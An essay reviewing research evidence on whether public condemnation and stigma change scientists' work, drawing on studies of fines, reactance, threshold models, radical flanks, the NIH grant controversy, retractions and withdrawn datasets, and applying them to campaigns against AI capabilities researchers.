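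This does not mean that penalties generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. When a French city later fined parents for late pickups, lateness fell, whereas it had risen in Haifa. The city justified the fine by explaining the trouble that lateness caused staff, scaled it to the delay and the parents' income, and could exclude children as a last resort. Because the city both appealed to parents' consciences and made the possible consequences more severe, its success does not show which explanation is right.

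### Shame and defiance

Critics of moral pressure expect it to provoke reactance. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a study of people from 89 countries, run between April and September 2020. Each participant saw one of two short messages about keeping a distance from others, or no message. The "controlling" message used pressure, which the researchers expected to work through shame, guilt and fear of other people's judgement. The "autonomy-supportive" message encouraged people to see the value of distancing for themselves.

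According to the summary in *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset*, people who read the controlling message reported being more motivated by a wish to avoid shame and social consequences than people who saw no message. They were also more defiant than people who read the supportive message. Neither message changed how much distancing people intended to do.

The result gives less support to the theory of reactance than it may seem to. Defiance differed between the two messages, but the supportive one may have calmed people down rather than the controlling one provoking them. Months of official advice may also have limited the effect of one short text. People who already kept their distance out of conviction did intend to do more of it in the long term, while those who did so to avoid disapproval intended to do less. But this is a correlation, and it may arise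 because people who dislike distancing feel the most pressure.

Boaz Barak, who resented his critics' condemnation but reported no change in his work, fits the same pattern. The experiment suggests that an engineer's angry reply is a poor predictor of what they will do next, and that an engineer who admits to feeling ashamed may carry on as before. Both inferences are uncertain, because the participants read an anonymous message once, whereas an engineer may hear the same criticism from friends for years.

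### How many dissenters it takes

A norm depends on what other people do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how individual decisions to join a riot combine. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining too. Instigators have a threshold of zero and riot even if nobody else does. Respectable citizens, who have more to lose from an arrest, may wait for 80% or 90% of the group.

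Suppose managers tell ten engineers to release an untested model. The first engineer will refuse whatever the others do. The second has a threshold of one, meaning they will refuse once one colleague has. The third has a threshold of two, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for all nine others. The first engineer's refusal leads the second to refuse, their two refusals lead the third to refuse, and this continues until all ten have refused and the release stops.

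Now suppose the engineer who needed to see one refusal needs to see two instead. The instigator refuses, nobody follows, and the other nine release the model. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two groups would look almost the same in a survey of the engineers' attitudes. In this example, critics could restore the full cascade by persuading any one of the nine to refuse unconditionally.

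The model implies that a campaign can fail without most people rejecting its message, or succeed without most people having had strong feelings. Only refusals that people see count toward their thresholds, so an engineer who quietly asks for a transfer does not encourage others to refuse. Public condemnation could lower thresholds by making refusal look respectable, or it could raise them if engineers came to see refusing as siding with people who had insulted them.

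Granovetter's argument is mathematical, and real thresholds are hard to observe. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) created a convention in the laboratory and then tried to overturn it. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, a "committed minority" who always used a different name.

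The confederates failed when they made up less than 25% of the group. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the last round, and those who had tried it earlier went back to the old one. Confederates who made up between 25% and 31% of the group won over most of the others every time, and in most of these groups they won over between 72% and 100%. The largest minority to fail made up 21% of its group and the smallest to succeed made up 25%, which in a group of 24 means five people and six.

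Campaigners could easily misuse the 25% figure, which Centola and colleagues warned is not universal. It comes from a game in which players didn't care what they called the face as long as their partner agreed. Once enough people used the new name, everyone else could earn more by switching to it. An engineer who stops doing capabilities research loses income even if a quarter of the profession has stopped, and a company that keeps going may gain from having fewer competitors. Centola and colleagues also simulated people with a bias towards the established convention and found that the minority had to be only slightly larger to change it, but that bias was mild compared with the incentive of a salary.

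The confederates never wavered, so they were also far more committed than people who agree with a statement in a survey. They met the other players constantly, whereas a quarter of all AI researchers might hold firmly to a norm and still have no effect on a company where almost nobody shares it. The confederates won the other players over by consistently behaving differently, without condemning anyone. This is closer to a researcher who always publishes a safety evaluation than to one who calls colleagues evil.

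### Extremists and their moderate allies

People other than its target also see condemnation. Barak claimed that radicals often delay the causes they support, and the evidence on this differs between the radicals themselves and their moderate allies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately and kept the description of the second group the same.

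In the animal-rights experiment, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic and poured animals' blood over delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, it damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Participants disliked these radical groups, but after reading about them, they supported the moderate group slightly more. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal-rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Each increase is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary.

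Simpson and colleagues favoured contrast as the explanation, because a peaceful march looks milder next to stone-throwing. Extreme aims alone did not raise support for the moderates. Demanding an end to all fossil fuels within a year, for example, only made the radical group less popular. The radicals also did not measurably help the wider cause, since participants were no more willing to eat less meat or support climate policies.

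Other experiments are less encouraging for radicals. In six by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used invented newspaper articles about protests. In a study of 485 people about a British university that had cut its sustainable catering, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In a study of 455 people about opposition to fracking in the United States, their presence reduced support for the radicals instead.

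These results offer some indirect support for Geoffrey Miller's plan to call AI developers evil. People who hear his view first may find a request for published safety tests more reasonable. But the effect is small, and the design may exaggerate it, because participants read about the moderates immediately after the radicals. Simpson and colleagues noted that with more time in between, people might confuse the two groups and blame both. They also thought a movement's opponents could encourage this confusion. An AI company, for example, might describe all its critics as extremists.

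It is also unclear whether moral insults belong with radical tactics or radical aims. Shunning an engineer is an action, but it is much milder than throwing stones. More importantly, the participants were onlookers, and nobody asked the employees in the cars what they thought. An experiment on public support can show whether condemnation helps to pass a law, but not whether the people condemned will work differently.

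### What AI researchers found convincing

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave about 28 machine-learning (ML) researchers eight essays and talks on the dangers of their work, none of which condemned AI researchers. They picked the participants at random from people who had published papers at three leading conferences in 2021. Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

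The ML researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. They most liked a series by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change as they grow, which they rated 5.7 on average. A talk by Gates about interviews with around 100 AI researchers averaged 5.4. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, which both argued directly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, ranked near the bottom. Gates and Burns noted that people already worried about AI tended to like both. In their comments, the ML researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence from experiments.

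The items differed in content as well as framing, so the ratings don't establish that a milder frame persuades better. A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's series made no explicit claim about human extinction and barely mentioned alignment. Researchers may have liked it because they had to accept less to agree with it. Participants could see the writers' names, so reputation may have influenced the ratings, and everyone received the readings in the same order. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet been paid by her when they rated her talk, which may have affected their ratings of it.

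The survey is best read as a record of opinion in 2022. AI systems have since become much more capable, so a warning that seemed speculative then may seem ordinary now. A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, let alone their research. The same commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and continue their career as before.

A better test would change one thing at a time. One reader suggested putting respected researchers' names on the unpopular texts, and another suggested asking how much each text had changed people's minds. An experimenter could also measure conduct. A conference could write to everyone who submits a paper on a new model, telling a random half that publishing without a safety evaluation is irresponsible and sending the others a neutral reminder. It could then compare how many final papers in each group include an evaluation.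 This would test the effect of criticizing an act, with little harm to anyone. No ethics committee would let an experimenter take away researchers' jobs and friends at random, so evidence about full stigma has to come from scientists whom other people have already condemned.

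## Surveys and interviews with scientists whose work was condemned

Scientists whose work has drawn public condemnation can say how they responded, although their memories are less reliable than direct measurements. The sociologist Joanna Kempner collected some of the most detailed accounts for *The Chilling Effect* (2008). She studied researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, whose grants critics had attacked as a waste of taxpayers' money. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none, so the researchers were responding to criticism and to fear of what might follow.

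### The attack on the NIH grants

In July 2003, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed cancelling five NIH grants. Four paid for studies of sexual behaviour, including one on the sexuality of ageing men and one on how mood affects sexual risk-taking. Toomey said such work deserved public money much less than research on devastating diseases, and asked "who thinks up this stuff?" The House of Representatives rejected his proposal by two votes.

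That October, Republicans at a congressional hearing asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants. The next day a committee staffer meant to send the agency a list of the ten, but instead sent one naming more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most were for work related to HIV and AIDS, such as studies of sexual behaviour and drug use. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore it, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant. The review found all the studies scientifically sound, and in January 2004 he defended them in a letter to Congress.

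Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers in 2005 and 2006, for about an hour each. She then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had come under attack, and 82 of them answered. Of these, 71% agreed that the controversy had created a "chilling effect", and 55% thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Yet only 34% thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen. Kempner attributes this gap to strategic self-censorship, which many researchers believed would still allow them to win grants.

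### Changed words and changed work

| What researchers reported doing | Share of the 82 who answered | Share of all 162 if nobody else did it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing "red flag" words from later applications | 51% | 26% |
| Reframing studies to make them less sensitive | 7% | 4% |
| Dropping studies or not renewing them | 17% | 9% |
| Changing jobs or leaving the country | 5% | 2% |

The figures in the last column are the lowest possible, because they are calculated as if none of the 80 people who didn't answer had changed anything. The true figures could be higher or lower than those in the middle column. Three people refused to take part because they feared that somebody might subpoena the data, and people with that fear may have censored themselves more than most. Eight others were enthusiastic about the study, perhaps because they wanted to speak out.

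The words that researchers removed included "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange". Most assumed that the coalition had found their grants by searching the NIH's public database for such words, so removing them was a sensible precaution. The researchers said that NIH project officers often recommended it. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most researchers considered the new wording cosmetic, but a few said that an officer's suggestions sometimes amounted to asking for a different project.

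About a quarter of respondents changed more than their wording. One sexuality researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead. Another set aside a proposal on men who have sex with men because of the political climate, although it only needed to be revised and resubmitted. Kempner writes in her abstract that a quarter of the sample eliminated entire topics, but in her detailed results only 17% dropped studies or let them lapse, while another 7% changed the emphasis or the people studied.

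Roughly one respondent in six stopped doing the research that critics had condemned. Far more continued it under another description, which made their work harder to follow. Kempner could not use keyword searches to check whether the NIH was funding less research on sexuality, because the researchers had removed the keywords. Similar pressure has returned since 2025. In a survey of 177 Yale faculty members by the university's chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a fifth said an administrator had asked them to change language about their courses, research or website.

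The same response in AI could do more damage. Suppose critics condemn experiments in which AI systems help build their successors, and a laboratory starts calling these experiments "productivity research". The laboratory attracts less criticism, but outside safety researchers no longer know which experiments to ask about.

Money helps explain why so many NIH researchers disguised their work. A quarter said the controversy had made them more likely to seek funding elsewhere, yet all but eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews they said that only federal grants could pay for the large projects they wanted to do. Because they could not easily leave the NIH, they tried not to alarm it. An engineer at an AI company depends on an employer who wants the work done, so has less reason to disguise it or give it up.

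Only four people reported changing their careers because of the controversy. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research. Kempner found even this number remarkable, since nobody had lost a grant.

About 10% of the researchers were proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called the listing a "badge of honor" and became more determined to finish their studies and publicise the results. This resembles reactance, but Kempner found that these researchers also censored themselves. A scientist who boasted to colleagues about offending Congress could still remove the word "homosexual" from the next application.

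Kempner had no comparison group, so she could not establish that the controversy caused these changes. Researchers always adapt their applications to what funders want, and some of the abandoned studies would have ended anyway. She counted only changes that researchers blamed on the controversy, but they were recalling events from two or three years earlier and had since won or lost the grants involved. Some may have blamed politics because that was more comfortable than admitting their proposal was weak. On the other hand, her sample left out students and junior researchers who may have avoided the subject after seeing what happened to senior colleagues.

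The source of the condemnation also limits the comparison with AI. Toomey had come within a few votes of cancelling grants, so the researchers had a practical reason to be careful even if they felt no shame. Some thought that the list was racist and sexist and that the people who wrote it were morally in the wrong. Colleagues' judgement is harder to dismiss in this way.

### Pressure from colleagues

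Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that much of the pressure on scientists comes from other scientists. They define scientific censorship as trying to keep ideas from an audience for reasons other than poor quality. "Soft" censorship is close to stigma because it works through ostracism, damage to reputation, or threats of either. Censors often mean well. A mentor may warn a student off a topic to protect the student's career, and a reviewer may reject a finding to protect a vulnerable group. In a 1948 survey of clinical and abnormal psychologists, 17% of men and 25% of women wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sex censored, some because they thought it would corrupt the young.

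Geoffrey Miller co-wrote the review and later urged critics to ostracise AI developers. The two positions are compatible because the review accepts that it may be reasonable to weigh the harm before publishing research that raises the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, and Miller considers advanced AI a danger of the same class.

Several of the review's percentages look less dramatic when compared with the original surveys. Its statement that nearly all US scientists censor their empirical beliefs to some extent rests on two surveys, one of psychology professors and the other of US university faculty in general. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, helped run the second survey, of 1,491 people. The review calls this survey national, but its lead author, Nathan Honeycutt, told Inside Higher Ed that it was not nationally representative,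 although he was fairly confident that it reflected faculty attitudes.

In that survey, 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media. This would include a chemist who only avoids arguing about politics online. The 25% who said they were very or extremely likely to hold back in academic publications are more relevant. 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, though some of them presumably ignored the pressure.

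The review also says that between 9% and 25% of academics, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. These figures come from a 2021 report by the political scientist Eric Kaufmann. Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes open debate in universities, cites lower figures from the same report. Among 706 American academics in the social sciences and humanities, 7% to 8% supported removing the scholar in most of the hypothetical cases, and 18% in the case with the most support. The two accounts probably combine different groups or questions, but in both, most academics did not support dismissal.

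Scientists can also mistake ordinary criticism for censorship. Clark and colleagues mention researchers who said they were censored for challenging mainstream views on COVID-19. Such claims are hard to confirm, because nobody knows whether reviewers would have accepted an equally flawed paper that reached a more popular conclusion.

### What psychologists fear and what they support

*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) reports in full the survey behind part of the review. In late 2021 the researchers invited 4,603 professors at leading universities to take part, and 470 answered at least some of the questions. The survey covered ten conclusions that other psychologists had described as taboo, such as the claim that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. Respondents rated how reluctant they would be to share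 their views on each conclusion in a professional setting, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The average ratings for the ten conclusions ranged from 26 to 50.

For nine of the ten conclusions, psychologists who were more confident in the conclusion were also more reluctant to speak. Open discussion may therefore make these conclusions look less popular among psychologists than they are. A stigma on AI capabilities research could distort debate in the same way if researchers who thought the danger exaggerated stopped saying so. Critics of the research might then mistake their silence for agreement.

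Respondents also rated how much they feared various penalties for sharing their own views. Later they rated how much they would support similar penalties against a scholar who gave a genetic or evolutionary explanation for differences between races or sexes.

| Penalty | Average fear of suffering it (0 to 100) | Average support for imposing it (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
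| Ostracism by peers | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels | 53 | 10 |
| Dismissal | 18 | 6 |

Clark and colleagues suggest that professors may overestimate how many of their colleagues want to punish them, or may be reacting to a small minority that does. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a few hostile people can do a lot of harm. If one academic in ten would vote against an applicant on moral grounds, a random panel of ten would have about a 65% chance of including at least one who would. A label can therefore frighten people even when most of the profession rejects it.

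People who condemn research may lose standing too. Respondents gave colleagues who petition to retract papers on moral grounds an average rating of 26, on a scale from 0 (maximum contempt) to 100 (maximum admiration). About 42% said that nobody should ever suppress a finding in social science. The rest would accept suppression in some cases, usually only with clear evidence of harm or proof that nothing else would prevent it. Only 1% thought the apparent possibility of harm was enough. People may well set a lower threshold for a technology that could kill them than for a psychological finding, but the answers suggest that critics of AI research will need to support their outrage with evidence.

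Tenure makes professors hard to dismiss, but tenured professors reported about as much self-censorship as the others, averaging 40.0 and 40.6 respectively on the combined scale. Clark and colleagues think this may be because tenure doesn't protect against ostracism, insults or attacks online, which professors feared most. Kempner also found no clear difference by tenure or seniority, although her sample may have been too small to detect one. A secure income does not seem to make people indifferent to their reputation, so highly paid AI engineers may not be indifferent either, but they have less contact with their critics than professors do.

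The survey measured willingness to speak, but a psychologist who stays silent at a conference may continue the same research. About 10% of those contacted responded, so the survey may also have missed the most cautious people, or the least interested.

### Scholars who faced a campaign

Some of the penalties that psychologists feared do happen. FIRE surveyed scholars who had been through campaigns to discipline or dismiss them. Of those who answered, 65% reported emotional distress, 47% had lost professional relationships, 40% said colleagues had shunned them at work, and 20% had lost their jobs. Many of them seem to have experienced stigma in Link and Phelan's strict sense. The true rates may be lower, because scholars who suffered most had more reason to answer a survey from an organisation that defends people like them.

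These losses do not show whether the scholars changed their research. More recent surveys suggest that people become careful in speech more readily than in research. Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* reports that 55% of faculty held back from expressing themselves openly outside their work and 40% did so with students. Yet 76% saw no change in academic freedom around research, and 22% saw a decline. The comparison is imperfect because faculty may have been holding back for years, whereas the question about research concerned a recent change.

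In Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, 11% of respondents said that government restrictions on research were compelling them to look for work in another state, abroad or outside academia. Many of them may never leave, whereas four of Kempner's respondents, about 5%, had already changed careers. The 11% were also responding to laws and policies, which can stop a project regardless of what colleagues think of it.

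### What AI researchers said they would refuse

In surveys, AI researchers have instead been asked about work that they themselves condemn. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from September and October 2019 of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 responded. Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them.

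The answers depended heavily on how the AI would be used. While 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% opposed work on military logistics as strongly. Respondents slightly favoured the logistics work on average. A campaign against "military AI" would therefore have asked many of these researchers to condemn work they approved of.

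Zhang and colleagues asked opponents of each use what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Among those who opposed autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Among everyone who answered about weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

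Respondents were predicting what they would do in a situation most of them would never face. Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning, and the survey combined the two. Respondents were more likely to work in academia than people who didn't reply, so the answers may not represent engineers at companies that could win military contracts. Still, by Granovetter's reasoning, a few visible resignations might be enough to prompt others.

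The survey had no question about whether respondents would refuse to make general AI systems more capable, which is the work that Miller wants to stigmatise. But the answers on safety and publication suggest that many would have accepted some restraint. Of the respondents, 68% wanted the field to give safety research more priority, and 59% agreed that institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. Only 22% thought that researchers must always share the trained model, compared with 84% for a general description of the methods, so a critic who asked a laboratory to withhold a dangerous model would not have broken a strong norm of openness. However, none of these measures would have required anyone to give up capabilities research.

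The survey is dated because it took place three years before the release of ChatGPT. The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who warned reporters in 2026 offer more recent testimony, but they are not a representative sample.

### Complying, hiding and hardening

The AI researchers who said they would refuse to work on weapons already thought the work was wrong. The NIH researchers generally thought their work was right, and far more of them disguised it than gave it up. As Goffman's account of shame would suggest, condemnation may stop work mainly when it strengthens a doubt the researcher already has. Researchers who think their critics are wrong but powerful are more likely to hide their work. The comparison is rough because the AI researchers were predicting what they would do, while the NIH researchers were recalling what they had done.

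People who hide their work can be hard to distinguish from people who comply. A psychologist who says nothing about a taboo conclusion may have changed their mind, lost interest or continued the work in private. Outsiders also tend to overestimate defiance, because defiant people are open about it. Kempner's proud researchers would have looked like proof that the attack had backfired if nobody had asked them about their applications.

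Staff at AI companies probably fall into all these groups. An engineer who already feels uneasy about releasing models without safety tests resembles the opponents of autonomous weapons, and criticism might persuade them to refuse to take part. The Anthropic employee who thought his capabilities work reduced the risk of catastrophe is closer to the NIH researchers. Critics who called him reckless would be asking him to abandon work he thought protected people, as Toomey did when he attacked studies meant to help prevent AIDS.

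## What researchers did next, measured in publications, data use and compliance

Joanna Kempner relied on what NIH researchers remembered changing and why they thought they had changed it. Citations, grant abstracts and inspection records don't depend on memory, and they include people who would never answer a survey. Economists and sociologists usually use such records to compare how much the condemned work changed after a scandal or a new rule with how much similar work changed over the same years without one. The difference is their estimate of the effect. But shame, fear, lack of money and an honest change of mind can all leave the same record, so explaining the effect also requires knowing what else happened at the time.

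### Research close to a scandal

In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Their paper was retracted less than a year later, and findings of fraud followed. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) recounts how South Korea then cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, while scientists elsewhere stopped building on Hwang's paper and some left the field. But in late 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of the Korean team's lesser claims pointed to other ways of producing stem cells.

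Azoulay and colleagues collected 1,104 retracted biomedical papers to see whether other scandals have the same effect. For each one, they used keywords assigned by professional indexers to find earlier papers on the same topic, and left out any that shared an author with the retracted paper. They compared citations to these related papers with citations to the papers printed just before and after them in the same journal issue.

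| What changed after a retraction | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Citations to the retracted paper itself | −69% |
| Citations to related papers, all retractions | −5.7% |
| Citations to related papers, after deliberate deception | −7.8% |
| Citations to related papers, after an honest mistake | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Citations to related papers by academics | −5.3% |
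| Citations to related papers by company scientists | −0.6% (could be chance) |
| New papers on the topic | −27% |

The rows after the first two cover only the 589 retractions that left nothing for other scientists to build on. Citations to the related papers kept pace with those to the comparison group before the retraction, then fell further and further behind.

Scientists may have avoided these topics because they learned there was little to find. The physicist Jan-Hendrik Schön, for example, faked spectacular results with organic materials, and later work suggests that nobody can get the effect he claimed from those materials. Leaving such a topic is sensible, but scientists may also leave a promising one because they fear for their reputations, as seems to have happened after Hwang.

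Azoulay and colleagues found two signs that reputation mattered. First, retractions hurt related research when the cause was fraud but not when it was honest error, although the retracted paper was worthless in both cases. Second, company scientists cut their citations of retracted papers as sharply as academics did, but barely cut their citations of related papers. This is what one would expect if academics were protecting their reputations, since company scientists depend less on academic esteem.

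Neither sign is conclusive. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may lead readers to suspect more undiscovered fraud in the same field, whereas an honest mistake does not. The academics' caution was also limited to basic research. They cited related papers about as often as before if a patent had ever cited those papers, so evidence that a finding was useful may have mattered more to them than the taint.

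The fall in new papers was a loss of only about one paper a year, because these "fields" were tiny and produced about four papers a year. NIH funding appeared to fall even further, by 74%, partly because there were fewer papers: the researchers counted a grant only if it led to a paper on the topic within three years.

Critics of AI research usually object that the work is dangerous, not that the results are false. Only nine of the 1,104 retractions concerned missing or faulty ethics approval. The study therefore offers little evidence about how scientists treat sound research they consider irresponsible, though it offers a good deal about how distrust spreads. If its findings do carry over to AI, academics will probably avoid a tainted topic more readily than company engineers will, and some careful researchers will probably leave along with the reckless ones.

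### People close to a scandal

Stigma can also spread from one person to another. In *Guilt by association* (2019), Hussinger and Pellens studied misconduct cases that the US Office of Research Integrity investigated between 1993 and 2008. They followed the culprits' former collaborators who had no connection to the misconduct. After a case, other researchers cited these collaborators 8–9% less than a control group.

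The Office publishes the names of the guilty, so readers could in principle have distinguished the guilty from the innocent. Hussinger and Pellens call the penalty stigma "by mere association", because the collaborators could not have known they were choosing to work with a future culprit. They compare it to Hollywood during the Red Scare, when actors who had worked with someone on the blacklist became less likely to get film roles.

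Collaborators may have lost some of these citations because they often study the same topic as the culprit, and Azoulay and colleagues found that whole topics lose citations after a fraud. Readers who cannot check every result may also have good reason to be wary of a cheat's former collaborators. A fall in citations also does not show that the collaborators changed their own research.

Hussinger and Pellens warn that whistleblowers may keep quiet if they expect to share the blame. Geoffrey Miller's offer of redemption to AI employees who expose their employers partly addresses this problem. But an engineer might still hesitate to report a dangerous test if critics would then shun everyone on the team, including innocent friends.

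Accusations unrelated to research better test whether moral disapproval alone reduces citations. The blog post *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* describes a study of 210 scientists at American universities who were publicly accused of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Other scientists cited the accused scientists' earlier papers less than they cited other papers in the same journal issues. The decline was steepest among people close to the accused in the co-author network, especially men.

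This decline is hard to explain as a judgement about quality, because an allegation of harassment doesn't make an old experiment less reliable. However, some of the accused may have lost their jobs or stopped speaking at conferences, and scientists who no longer promote their work tend to be cited less. Close colleagues may also have cited them less simply because they had stopped working together.

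The penalty falls more heavily on less eminent scientists. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of teams that had a paper retracted. Scientists in the top tenth for eminence lost hardly any citations to their other papers, while the rest lost significantly more. Readers may have had better evidence about the famous scientists, or may have assumed that a junior colleague was to blame. Either way, a campaign against the head of an AI laboratory could harm the laboratory's junior researchers more than its head.

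### New laws and restricted funding

Public alarm about a field often brings new laws and new money as well as criticism. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 restricted who could work with dangerous pathogens and added many procedures. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) studied research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after these laws, counting the papers, researchers and newcomers each year. They found that the field grew after 2002, and the measures together pointed to an overall stimulus to research.

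Research on anthrax and Ebola became much more expensive after the laws. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reported that every million dollars of funding produced 17 anthrax papers before the laws and only three afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to six. It stayed the same for *Klebsiella*, another bacterium, which was used as a comparison. Elizabeth Casman, one of the study's researchers, told CMU Portugal that the cost of a paper had risen roughly two- to fivefold. According to Discover's *Study*, the scientists she spoke to all complained about paperwork.

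Paperwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the government also increased funding for this research. A sudden increase in funding can lower the number of papers per dollar even without new rules, for instance if laboratories spend the money on buildings or projects that take years to finish. *Klebsiella* research is a poor guide to what would have happened without the rules, because it didn't get the same increase in funding either.

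Dias and colleagues did not measure stigma, and their results show little sign of it. Newcomers entered a field that the government had made both more burdensome and better funded. A rule that makes AI capabilities research more burdensome might likewise raise its cost without reducing the number of people doing it, if investors are willing to pay.

Many people did think stem cell research was wrong. Obtaining human embryonic stem cells destroys an embryo two to four days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. ITIF (2012), an American think tank, described this as a ban on federal funding. But Furman, Murray and Stern noted in an earlier draft of their study of the policy that it had also enabled the first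 federal money for such research.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to compare changes in the research affected by the policy with changes in research it did not affect. According to ITIF's summary, American output fell 35% to 40% below the level expected without the policy. It recovered after 2003, mainly because of scientists at elite American institutions and those with foreign partners.

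The pattern of recovery suggests that money and facilities mattered more than shame. People who objected to destroying embryos in 2001 presumably still objected in 2004, but by then well-connected scientists had found ways to continue. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, the neuroscientist Fred Gage said he was limiting his work on embryonic stem cells because it took up time and resources. Work outside the federal limits required private money and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy had increased funding worldwide by bringing in state governments, companies and charities.

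Moral disapproval may have caused the funding limits. That would support Miller's claim that stigma makes restrictive laws easier to pass, but it would be little evidence that scientists stop because they feel ashamed. The elite scientists who recovered first are the closest comparison to frontier AI companies, which have never depended on federal grants.

### Data that stayed in use after its withdrawal

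Other scientists largely stop citing a retracted paper, but withdrawing a dataset seems to be less effective. Machine-learning researchers train and test their systems on shared datasets, some of which contain pictures of people who never agreed to take part. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers that used three such datasets. The creators of two, the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M and the person-recognition dataset DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them, while the third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still available.

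According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the two withdrawals followed concerns from other researchers, but such datasets continue to exist and researchers have published hundreds of papers using systems trained on them. Unlike the studies of retractions, this count has no comparison group. Use of the datasets may have fallen a lot despite the hundreds of papers, and some of those projects had probably begun before the withdrawals.

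Researchers have practical reasons to keep using withdrawn datasets. Taking down the official copy doesn't delete the copies on other people's computers. A researcher who claims to have beaten an earlier system needs to test the new one on the same data. The objection to these collections concerned consent and privacy, so the pictures remained as useful for training as before.

Azoulay and colleagues found something similar among papers. Those retracted for reasons that left their results intact, such as plagiarism or accidental double publication, lost 38% of their citations, while those whose results nobody could trust lost 73%.

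Like the withdrawn data, an AI model released without safety tests still works. If outsiders can download it, thousands of people may keep copies even after critics persuade its developer to take it down. Condemnation is probably most effective before the release. The ethics report suggests that an independent organisation could look after a dataset throughout the dataset's existence, but says researchers would be unlikely to get much funding or recognition for this work in a field that mainly rewards better results.

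### How inspectors treated nursing homes

John Braithwaite predicted that shaming improves behaviour only if the people doing it do not cast the offender out. He and Toni Makkai tested this on Australian nursing homes in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994). They grouped inspection teams by whether the inspectors favoured reintegrative shaming, tolerance and understanding, or a more stigmatising approach to homes that broke the rules.

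Compliance improved significantly in homes visited by the reintegrative teams and fell by about the same amount in homes visited by the stigmatising teams. The change in homes visited by the tolerant teams was between the two. Shaming worked only where the home and its inspectors depended on one another.

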